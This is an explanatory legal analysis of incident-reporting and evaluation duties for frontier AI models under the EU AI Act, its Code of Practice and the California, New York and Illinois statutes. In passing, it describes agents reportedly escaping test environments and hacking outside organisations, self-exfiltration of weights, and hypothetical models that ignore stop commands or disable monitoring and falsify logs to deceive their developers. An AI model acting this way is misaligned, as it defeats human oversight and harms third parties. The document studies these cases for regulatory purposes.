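# Serious incidents and adequate safety evaluation under the rules for frontier AI models

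## Which models and companies the rules cover

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train them on very broad data, and people can use them for almost any task, from drafting a letter to writing software. Few companies have the money and computing power to build one. The European Union's AI Act and laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted since September 2025 place special duties on those companies, because a failure or misuse of such a capable model could hurt many people at once.

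All four laws require a developer (the company that trains the model, which EU law calls the "provider") to report serious incidents to a public authority, evaluate its models for severe risks, and mitigate the risks it finds. The statutes only partly define how bad an incident must be to require a report, how thorough an evaluation must be, and how small the remaining risk must be. The developer makes these judgements first, about its own product and usually out of public view, so the wording of the statutes matters a great deal.

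A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. Elicitation means drawing out the model's full ability in such a test through better prompts, extra tools or further training. A tester who does too little of this will underestimate the model. Mitigation means any measure that lowers a risk, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, restricting access, or protecting its weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

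California's legislators explained the narrow scope in the text of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They feared that advanced systems could enable hacking and biological attacks or escape human control, and they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose the same dangers, and that new legislation might then be needed. The European Commission similarly describes the EU's category as covering risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

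### The EU test

The AI Act's heaviest duties for models fall on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one specific to a model's high-impact capabilities. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many users or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, in practice through products that other firms build on the model.

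Article 55 sets out the duties, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page prints them alongside that definition. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track, document and report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its hardware.

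A regulator would struggle to apply such a broad definition to each model, so the Act also sets a threshold based on training computation. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, as consolidated in July 2026, a model falls into the category if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros) floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications.

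A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) for each token (a fragment of a word) of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well over the EU threshold.

A provider whose model is above the threshold may contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing, from the model's actual capabilities, that it presents none, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation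 of General-Purpose AI models*, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the computing power used. In its answers to frequently asked questions, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

A recital in the Act describes 10^25 as an initial threshold that regulators should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplement with direct measures of capability. The Commission can make these changes without a new act of parliament, but the July 2026 text still has the original figure.

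### The state tests

SB 53 sets a fixed threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Any model above it is a frontier model, whatever its measured abilities, and no official can classify a model below the threshold as one. The 400-billion-parameter model above would fall outside the Californian law, since it would need about 42 trillion tokens of training text to reach the threshold. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A company also becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training with the intention of using that much computing power, so it can have this status before it has a finished model.

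Under a second test, based on revenue, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Most of the law applies only to large developers, but every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents (the states' term for reportable events), publish basic facts about each new model it deploys, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains, among other things, how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what mitigations it then applies, and how it reviews whether they are adequate.

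The state laws therefore regulate evaluation and mitigation indirectly. Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate and mitigate, and the Commission can disagree with the result. In California, the company picks its own thresholds, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own commitments. This makes the law easier to enforce against a developer that ignores its framework, but harder to enforce against one that follows a weak one.

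New York adopted the same thresholds through an amendment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment introduced the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, and the law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer almost word for word. It covers Anthropic and OpenAI, among other companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

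Suppose a company with $80 million in revenue trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations and offers it in California and the EU. In the EU, it must meet every obligation in Article 55, because Article 51 contains no revenue test. In California, it must report critical safety incidents but does not need a framework. If it fails to report an incident, the Act's civil penalty does not apply, because that penalty covers only large frontier developers. If the company were a subsidiary of a big technology group, the group's revenue would count, and California's full set of duties would apply.

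A fixed threshold is still useful because a company can work out before training whether it will cross 10^26, whereas an argument about capability can begin only once there is a model to test. But developers learn to get more ability out of the same computing power, so a dangerous model may one day fall below the threshold. California addresses this with a yearly review. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on whether to update the definitions. It must consider, among other factors, whether parties other than the developer could verify who is covered, which is difficult with computing power because outsiders can usually only estimate it. The Legislature decides whether to make any change the department recommends.

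### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short and general, so a provider could reasonably be unsure what "state of the art" testing requires. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a Safety and Security chapter that turns the article into detailed commitments and covers only models with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory writes a safety framework, gives the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises these providers) an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it, submits a report on each model before release, and goes ahead only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. In making that finding, it must leave a safety margin in case weak elicitation hid part of the model's ability.

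Signing a code of practice is voluntary. Under Article 55, providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard, a formal European technical standard, is published. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Signing spares a company the work of developing its own method and persuading the Commission that it is adequate. It may also help a company facing a fine, because the European Commission's *Article 101* text requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount.

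A provider that signs the Code and does everything on its list can still face a finding that its evaluation was inadequate. Under Article 55, only providers that follow a harmonised standard receive a presumption of conformity, meaning that the regulator starts by assuming they comply. Under the Code's stated objectives, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

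Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Article 55 still applies to Meta, which has to make its own case for how it complies.

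### Dates, authorities and fines

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). In the EU, providers of models placed on the market from 2 August 2025 have had to comply since that date, but the AI Office could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the dates and penalties for Illinois.

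| Law | In force | Who receives incident reports | Maximum fine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission; WSGR Data Advisor |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | AGORA |
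| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Wiley |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and yearly independent audits from 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Illinois General Assembly; Morrison Foerster |

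As of December 2026, only the EU and Californian rules are binding, and the AI Office has had its enforcement powers for four months. The Office says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use formal requests and fines only if these don't resolve the problem.

The EU can impose much larger fines than California. For a provider with €10 billion in turnover, the EU ceiling is €300 million. Below €500 million in turnover, the ceiling is a flat €15 million, which could be a very large share of a small company's income. The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. In California, a company that only just qualifies as large risks at most 0.2% of its annual revenue for a single violation, and that share falls as revenue rises. Fines for several violations would add up, but the total would probably matter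 much less to the biggest developers than the publicity of a lawsuit, which only the state's Attorney General can bring.

The public will see little of what developers report. California and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Both states instead provide for yearly summaries with identifying details removed, starting on 1 January 2027 in California and in 2029 in Illinois. In the EU, the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect information that authorities obtain under Article 55.

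The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Illinois lawmakers modelled their bill on the other two states' laws partly to help create a national standard, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. The lawmakers estimated that the three states together account for roughly 40% of the US AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. The law firm Crowell & Moring calls the result "essentially a national framework" in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

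Congress could displace this framework. The Trump administration has pushed for a single federal law to replace the state laws, and by its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. All three states also let a developer meet certain state duties by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent. Only in Illinois must that federal rule also require independent audits.

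## How EU law defines a serious incident

Under Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Article 3(49) defines a serious incident, and the same definition applies to a second reporting duty, in Article 73, for providers of high-risk AI systems. These are systems for sensitive uses, such as sorting job applicants or scoring borrowers.

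### The elements of Article 3(49)

A serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four harms:

- a person dies or suffers serious harm to health;
- critical infrastructure suffers a disruption of its management or operation that is both serious and irreversible;
- someone infringes obligations in EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights;
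- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

So something must go wrong with an AI system and cause one of these harms. On a plain reading, a dangerous event that caused none of them is not a serious incident.

Several terms in the definition are imprecise. "Serious" qualifies three of the four harms, but the Act sets no minimum number of injured people, sum of money or length of time. The Act also sets no limit on how "indirectly" an incident can lead to harm, so the causal chain could run through a doctor, an employer or another company's software. "Irreversible" is hard to apply to infrastructure because engineers can eventually repair most of it. If a cyberattack cut off a city's electricity for a week, few people would deny that the disruption was serious, but a developer could argue that it was reversible because the power came back. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has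 criticised the definition's vague and undefined terms, which make it hard for companies to design reporting procedures.

The category of harm to fundamental rights is too broad as written because it omits the word "serious". Taken literally, it would cover a recruitment tool that unlawfully rejected a single applicant because of her ethnicity.

### How the Commission reads the definition

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, gives the fullest official reading of the definition. It covers only high-risk systems and expressly excludes reports about general-purpose models under Article 55. Model developers can still use its reasoning because the definition is the same, but they can't be sure the AI Office will apply it to them in the same way.

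The Commission reads the first element broadly. The Act does not define "incident", so the draft draws on other EU laws, which generally define incidents by their actual or potential bad consequences. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. A system malfunctions when it does not work as intended or falls short of the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. The Commission does not strictly separate incidents from malfunctions. Its examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. These are common, so in practice whether a provider must report depends on the harm and the causal link.

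The Commission uses a but-for test for causation. An incident is a cause if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. The draft's examples of indirect causation all have a person or an organisation between the system and the harm. In one, a system misreads a medical image, a physician relies on it and makes the wrong diagnosis, and the treatment harms the patient. In another, a lender refuses a loan because a scoring system wrongly flagged the applicant as unreliable. In a third, an employer looks only at applications that passed a biased AI filter.

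A but-for test on its own would cover a very wide range of incidents, since almost every harm has many causes. The Commission's draft therefore limits the test to systems used for their intended purpose or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way, and excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors. A physician who trusts a faulty analysis makes an error that the provider should have expected. But the draft has no test for separating expected errors from unexpected ones, and a provider that would rather not report an incident has an incentive to call the error unexpected.

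The draft is most specific about harm to health. Its definition of serious harm draws on guidance for medical devices and covers any life-threatening illness or injury, any temporary or permanent impairment of a body function, and any condition that requires or prolongs a hospital stay. A psychological disease counts if it keeps a person from significant activities, including day-to-day functioning.

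A disruption of infrastructure is serious if, for example, it could imminently threaten lives, destroys key infrastructure or disrupts social and economic activities. The Commission's signs of irreversibility include:

- a need to rebuild physical structures;
- contamination of water, soil or air;
- permanent loss of essential records;
- loss of a substation or satellite that takes years to replace.

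This makes the classification depend partly on the victim's precautions. Suppose the same AI-assisted attack wipes the patient records of two hospitals. One restores them from backups within days, but the other has no usable backups. Only the second has suffered an irreversible disruption, although the system behaved identically in both cases. If a provider cannot yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible, the Commission still wants an initial report.

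Damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose, and the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. For a machine that cost €200,000, that means a loss of more than €10,000. Even a €15,000 repair would probably not qualify if the machine still works. The Commission also considers the property's cultural value, the effect on people's livelihoods, how permanent the damage is and whether it leads to further damage. These criteria suit machines and buildings much better than a compromised server or a stolen database, which matters for frontier models because hacking is among the main risks they pose. For the environment, the draft relies on existing EU directives, under which seriousness depends on how large, lasting and reversible the damage is.

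For fundamental rights, the Commission would require reports only of infringements that interfere significantly, and on a large scale, with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It argues that authorities would otherwise receive reports that need no action from them. This limit is sensible but hard to find in the text of Article 3(49), and the EU's courts, which make the final decision on what the Act means, could reject it.

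The Commission took comments on the draft until 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published it.

Model providers have even less guidance, as there appear to be no separate guidelines on what makes an incident serious when a model is involved. The Commission published a reporting template for them on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template lists the facts to include in a report once a provider has decided to file one. The AI Office's answers to frequently asked questions about general-purpose models also cover incident reporting, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*.

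### A definition for systems and a duty for models

Article 3(49) refers to an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system, but Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider of the AI model to report serious incidents. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. A system is the product built around it, with an interface, instructions, tools and other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built by OpenAI, which also sells access to its models to other companies that build their own systems.

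This mismatch hardly matters when one company makes both the model and the system, but it matters a lot when thousands of firms build on the same model. The model's developer may not know that a product exists, let alone that it has failed, and the fault may lie in the other firm's software. Article 55 refers only to "relevant information about serious incidents". A developer could read this as covering every incident in any system that contains its model, or only incidents that the model caused.

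The idea of a malfunction is also hard to apply to frontier models. An observer can tell when a credit-scoring system fails because its purpose is narrow, but a frontier model is supposed to do almost anything. A model that writes working attack software for a criminal has done the programming task correctly. To bring this within Article 3(49), a lawyer would have to call it an "incident" or argue that the model's safeguards malfunctioned. The Commission's limit on indirect causation is also much weaker here, because a great deal of misuse of a general-purpose model is reasonably foreseeable.

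How the definition applies before release is even less clear. A developer that tests an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps) has arguably assembled an AI system, but nobody has placed that system on the market. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations has raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment.

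### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) resolves part of this for the companies that signed it. Its Commitment 9, on serious incidents, uses a reporting trigger that suits models better. A signatory must report if its model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to a listed harm, or if it suspects such a link "with reasonable likelihood". It therefore does not need to work out whose software failed before it files. The commitment applies "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release.

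Signatories also promise to look for incidents in other companies' products. They review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and they tell users and business customers about any direct channels for reporting. A signatory's first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. A later report adds a root cause analysis, including the inputs people gave the model and any mitigations that failed.

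Measure 9.3 of the Code sorts reportable events into four groups, with deadlines of two to 15 days. Three groups follow the harms in Article 3(49), with the clarification that harm to health can be mental. The fourth, which has no counterpart in the Act, is "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". Such a breach is reportable even if it causes no injury or damage. Exfiltration here means that an unauthorised person, or the model itself, accesses the weights or transfers them out of secure storage.

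It is unclear how much the word "serious" narrows this group. The Code's glossary treats whatever follows "including" as the minimum a term covers. On that basis, every cyberattack that a model's involvement led to would count as a serious breach, even one that only defaced a hobbyist's website. A developer could reply that "serious" would then mean nothing, and that the drafters had only grave attacks in mind.

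The Code also defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". A signatory does not have to file a separate report for a near miss, but it must take near misses into account when it identifies its model's risks, and must reassess its safety framework if they suggest that those risks are no longer acceptable. It may also have to include data on near misses in a report about a serious incident if its post-release monitoring has found a pattern connected to that incident.

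The signatories recognise in a recital, an introductory statement of principle, that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". act legal compares this to EU privacy law, under which reporting a data breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, and adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice. The recital should make cautious companies somewhat more willing to report borderline cases. But it doesn't grant immunity, and the AI Office both receives the reports and investigates breaches of the Act.

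According to the same recital, the relevant records may be scattered by the time a developer hears of an incident, or its systems may have overwritten them. Signatories therefore keep track of relevant information before an incident occurs and retain it for at least five years.

### Whether the Code can widen the duty

Theft of a model's weights is the first example in the Code's group of cybersecurity breaches, but it is hard to fit into Article 3(49) if the thieves copy the weights and do nothing with them. The developer has lost one of its most valuable assets, but the original weights are still on its servers, nobody has been hurt, and no infrastructure has stopped working. It also isn't clear that an AI system has malfunctioned, since the failure was in the company's security. This leaves open whether a signatory that doesn't report the theft breaks the law.

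The text gives good grounds for answering no. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition "shall prevail" over any competing interpretation of a term that Article 3 of the Act defines, and "serious incident" is one of those terms. In Commitment 9, signatories promise to report serious incidents, and Measure 9.3 is headed "Reporting timelines". On this reading, the measure only sets how quickly signatories should report events that already meet the Act's definition. A voluntary code also cannot amend a statute. If it could, failing to report the same theft would break the law for a company that had signed the Code but not for a non-signatory such as Meta.

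The cybersecurity group still has a use on this narrow reading, under which the theft of weights counts only when it also leads to death, damage or another statutory harm. A cyberattack that seriously damages property would otherwise fall under the 15-day deadline, and the cybersecurity group shortens this to five days. This weakens the objection that the narrow reading makes the group pointless.

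A better argument for the wider duty is that companies can promise more than the law requires. Under its own terms, the Code should be interpreted purposively, with a focus on assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and the theft of a frontier model's weights is clearly relevant to that. Signatories accepted the Code with the cybersecurity group in it, and act legal describes their commitments under Commitment 9 as "binding obligations". A company that ignores part of Measure 9.3 can hardly rely on the Code to show compliance, and would have to defend its conduct directly under Article 55.

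The Act's definition of a serious incident can also cover many breaches without being widened. If an intruder takes personal data, someone may have infringed EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. If an attack destroys files or disables equipment, it may have caused serious harm to property. This reading covers many attacks on outside organisations but not the quiet theft of model weights, and the Commission's large-scale test for rights would exclude smaller attacks.

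The narrow reading is probably right about the statutory duty, because the glossary directly addresses this kind of conflict. The wider promise still matters for signatories, mainly because it affects their standing with the AI Office. A prudent signatory would report the theft in any case, since reporting would do it little harm and silence would look terrible if the weights turned up elsewhere.

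Commentators disagree about whether the Act required OpenAI to report a July 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI did report it to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report. OpenAI did not report two other incidents, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be reading the duty fairly narrowly. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

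### A wrong dose through a pharmacy app

A hypothetical case shows how the elements work together. A pharmacy chain's app has a chatbot that runs on a frontier model the chain rents from a developer. A patient has a new prescription for methotrexate, an arthritis drug normally taken once a week. She asks the chatbot how often to take it, and it tells her to take it every day. She follows the advice for a week and is admitted to hospital with poisoning.

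The chatbot is an AI system because it takes in a question and generates a recommendation. If the chain meant it to answer questions about medicines, it has also malfunctioned. Even if the chain meant it only for opening hours and deliveries, people will foreseeably ask a pharmacy's chatbot about doses, and the answer would still count as unexpected behaviour.

The harm is serious under the Commission's draft because the patient needed a hospital stay. One patient is enough, since Article 3(49) refers to "a person". If she had felt sick for an evening and recovered at home, the harm would probably not have been serious. If a doctor had treated her at home to prevent lasting damage, it might still have counted as serious, because the draft also covers medical intervention that prevents a life-threatening illness or an impairment.

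The causal link is indirect because the patient herself took the tablets. It meets the but-for test if she would otherwise have followed the label. A pharmacist who saw the chatbot's answer and approved it would not break the causal chain, just as the physician does not break it in the Commission's example of the misread image. The result could change if the chatbot had given the correct dose and the patient had misread it, because the Commission excludes unexpected errors by users.

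So this is a serious incident, but it is less clear who must report it. The pharmacy chain must report it under Article 73 only if it is the provider of a high-risk system. If the chatbot is high-risk because it counts as a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights, and harm to patients falls under the separate rules for medical devices. The AI Office might therefore hear about the case only from the model's developer.

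Under the Code, the developer must report within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. It may learn this late or never, because the patient will complain to the pharmacy, and the pharmacy may not think to tell the company that supplies the model. The Code requires the developer to monitor public sources and to make reporting easier for others, but a single poisoning may never reach the news.

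In a variant of this case, the model correctly answers "once a week", but a fault in the pharmacy's software cuts the sentence short, and the patient sees only "Take one dose once". She takes a second dose later that day because she thinks the first one didn't work, and goes to hospital. An AI system has still malfunctioned and contributed to serious harm, so Article 3(49) may well apply. Under the Code, the developer would have to ask whether the "involvement" of its model led to the harm. Under a strict but-for test, it could have, because the model produced the sentence that the software cut. The developer could reasonably argue that a model which answered correctly did not lead to the harm, and neither the Act nor the Code settles the point.

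The original case also shows that the definition poorly matches the purpose of Article 55, which exists because of systemic risks. One wrong dose is not a systemic risk, but the developer should report it because nothing in Article 55(1)(c) limits reports to systemic harms. Theft of the same model's weights would put the public in far greater danger, yet the Act on its own would probably not require a report until someone used those weights to cause harm. A popular model could also produce many dosage errors in a short time. The Code makes reporting them more manageable by letting signatories combine similar incidents in one report and match the level of detail to the severity of the harm.

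## How US state laws define a critical safety incident

In California, the developer would probably not have to report the methotrexate poisoning, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and one patient's illness is far from a catastrophe. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers a short list of much rarer events. It defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

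- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or exfiltration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

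New York and Illinois have adopted the same list. Two of its four items depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which also determines what a large developer's safety framework has to address.

### Catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property damage or losses of more than $1 billion. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

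- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, from information publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, and from other software combined with the model if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

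Property can be tangible or intangible, so destroyed data or stolen cryptocurrency could count towards the $1 billion, but a fall in the value of shares does not. If an attack destroyed $400 million of a listed company's data and equipment and reduced its market value by $3 billion, only the $400 million would count.

The words "single incident" could exclude some very large losses. Suppose a model acting on its own extorts $10 million from each of 150 companies. The total is $1.5 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 150 separate incidents. An earlier draft of SB 53 also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct". Trade associations objected that this contradicted "single incident" and greatly widened the bill. Lawmakers removed the phrase, and its removal would help the developer's argument.

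The condition about human oversight is even more important. If a criminal gang directs a model through each stage of an attack on a power grid, the attack doesn't fit the second item, however many people die. If the gang tricked the model into ignoring its safety training, a lawyer could argue that the model evaded its developer's control. The developer could reply that the gang evaded that control, while the model obeyed its user throughout. SB 53 does not define "evading", so either side could be right.

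Much of the knowledge behind a biological weapon is available in scientific papers, so a developer might invoke the exclusion for public information by saying that its model only repeated them. But in its analysis of the final bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) contrasts a search engine, which can point people to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model, which can combine that information and guide a user through making one. On that reasoning, a step-by-step protocol assembled from scattered papers is not "substantially similar" to the papers.

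### Incidents that require harm

An incident involving model weights meets SB 53's threshold only if it causes bodily injury, though one injury is enough and it need not be serious. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model and simply kept them, SB 53 would not require a report, whereas the EU's Code of Practice lists theft of weights as a reportable breach. Financial harm does not count as injury. If the thieves used the model to steal $900 million from banks without injuring anyone, SB 53 would still not require a report, because the loss would be too small for a catastrophic risk.

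A developer would also struggle to connect the theft of a model to an injury. Once the thieves run the model on their own computers, the developer has no record of what they do with it. If hackers shut down a hospital six months later and a patient dies, investigators may never find out which model the hackers used. The developer would know about the theft, which it does not have to report, but would not know whether the theft had led to a death or injury that it must report.

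SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly, so that unauthorised access to weights also counts if it leads to property damage. The chapter uses this definition only to help identify the employees it protects, who are those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't widen the developer's duty to report, so an employee's job could include preventing incidents that her employer doesn't have to report.

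Loss of control also requires death or bodily injury, and the statute doesn't define "loss of control". A natural reading is that the model acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot promptly stop it. Suppose an agent that runs a warehouse ignores a stop command and drives a forklift into a worker, breaking her wrist. The developer must report this. If the agent instead ignores the command and deletes $300 million worth of records, the developer need not report it, because nobody was injured. An ordinary mistake, such as a wrong answer about a medicine, probably isn't a loss of control, since the operator can still correct the model or switch it off.

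It is less clear how much harm the "materialisation of a catastrophic risk" requires. Suppose terrorists use a frontier model's expert-level help to make a nerve agent and release it in a crowded station, but their device fails and only three people die. On a strict reading, a risk of more than 50 casualties materialises only when there are more than 50 casualties, so this attack would not count. On a looser reading, it would count because the dangerous event happened and did some harm.

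The strict reading fits the words better, because the number of casualties is part of the definition of the risk. But courts must construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and the legislature wrote in its findings that timely reports should inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The Assembly committee seems to have expected the law to cover even more. Its example of an incident that developers must report immediately is "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon". If the police seized that weapon before anyone used it, it would have caused no harm, and the case would not count as a critical safety incident on either reading. The law's faster deadline for imminent danger would not cover the case either, because it applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident.

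### Deception of the developer

Deception is the only item on the list that requires no harm, so only a report of deception can warn the authorities before somebody gets hurt. Deception counts as an incident only if it meets several conditions.

The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer. A model that switches off its monitoring software and writes false log entries to hide this would qualify. If it switched off the software openly, it would not obviously have deceived anyone, although it might be just as dangerous. Lying to a customer does not count unless the lie also helps to subvert the developer's controls.

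The exception for testing covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". If testers build a scenario to tempt a model into lying about its monitoring, the developer does not have to report the lie. But the exception does not apply if the model deceives its supervisors during a routine test of its programming ability, because nobody designed that test to elicit deception. This is a sensible distinction, because a company that had to report every lie it provoked would have a reason to stop testing for deception.

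The hardest condition to apply is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer has to compare its risk estimates from before and after it learned of the deception. If its estimate of the yearly chance that its model would contribute to a catastrophe rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, the estimated risk has tripled but is still tiny, and the statute does not specify whether the relative or the absolute change matters. Hardly any developer could defend such precise numbers. A developer that trusts its other safeguards to stop the model could sincerely conclude that the risk has not changed.

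An agent that breaks into another company's systems may therefore fall outside the list if it injures nobody, causes less than $1 billion in damage and does not deceive its developer. Bastians and Herbosch mention recent assessments that the state laws may be ill-equipped for events like OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's amended RAISE Act (State Senate bill *S. 8828*) repeats both of California's definitions almost word for word. The numerical thresholds, the three ways a model can cause a catastrophe, the exclusions and the four kinds of incident are the same. New York's changes are in the surrounding provisions.

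New York requires a report once a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes this as a significant concession to legislators, since Governor Hochul's own proposal, like California's law, required reports only when an incident had definitely occurred. The change helps when the facts are unclear, but it doesn't lower the level of harm required. A developer that reasonably believes someone has stolen its weights doesn't have to report the theft to New York until it also reasonably believes that the theft has led to an injury.

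New York also lets a large developer assert that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, see this as the governor's attempt to soften the threat of liability. The provision does not excuse a developer from reporting. A company could report that a stolen copy of its model had injured someone and still assert that the thieves were responsible, which should make its lawyers a little more willing to approve the report.

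New York has more ways than California to clarify or update its definitions. Its new office can issue rules, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, and could perhaps use them to explain what "loss of control" means. Its yearly report may also recommend changes to any part of the law. In California, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services make regulations only to recognise equivalent federal standards, and the state's yearly review of definitions does not cover catastrophic risk or critical safety incidents.

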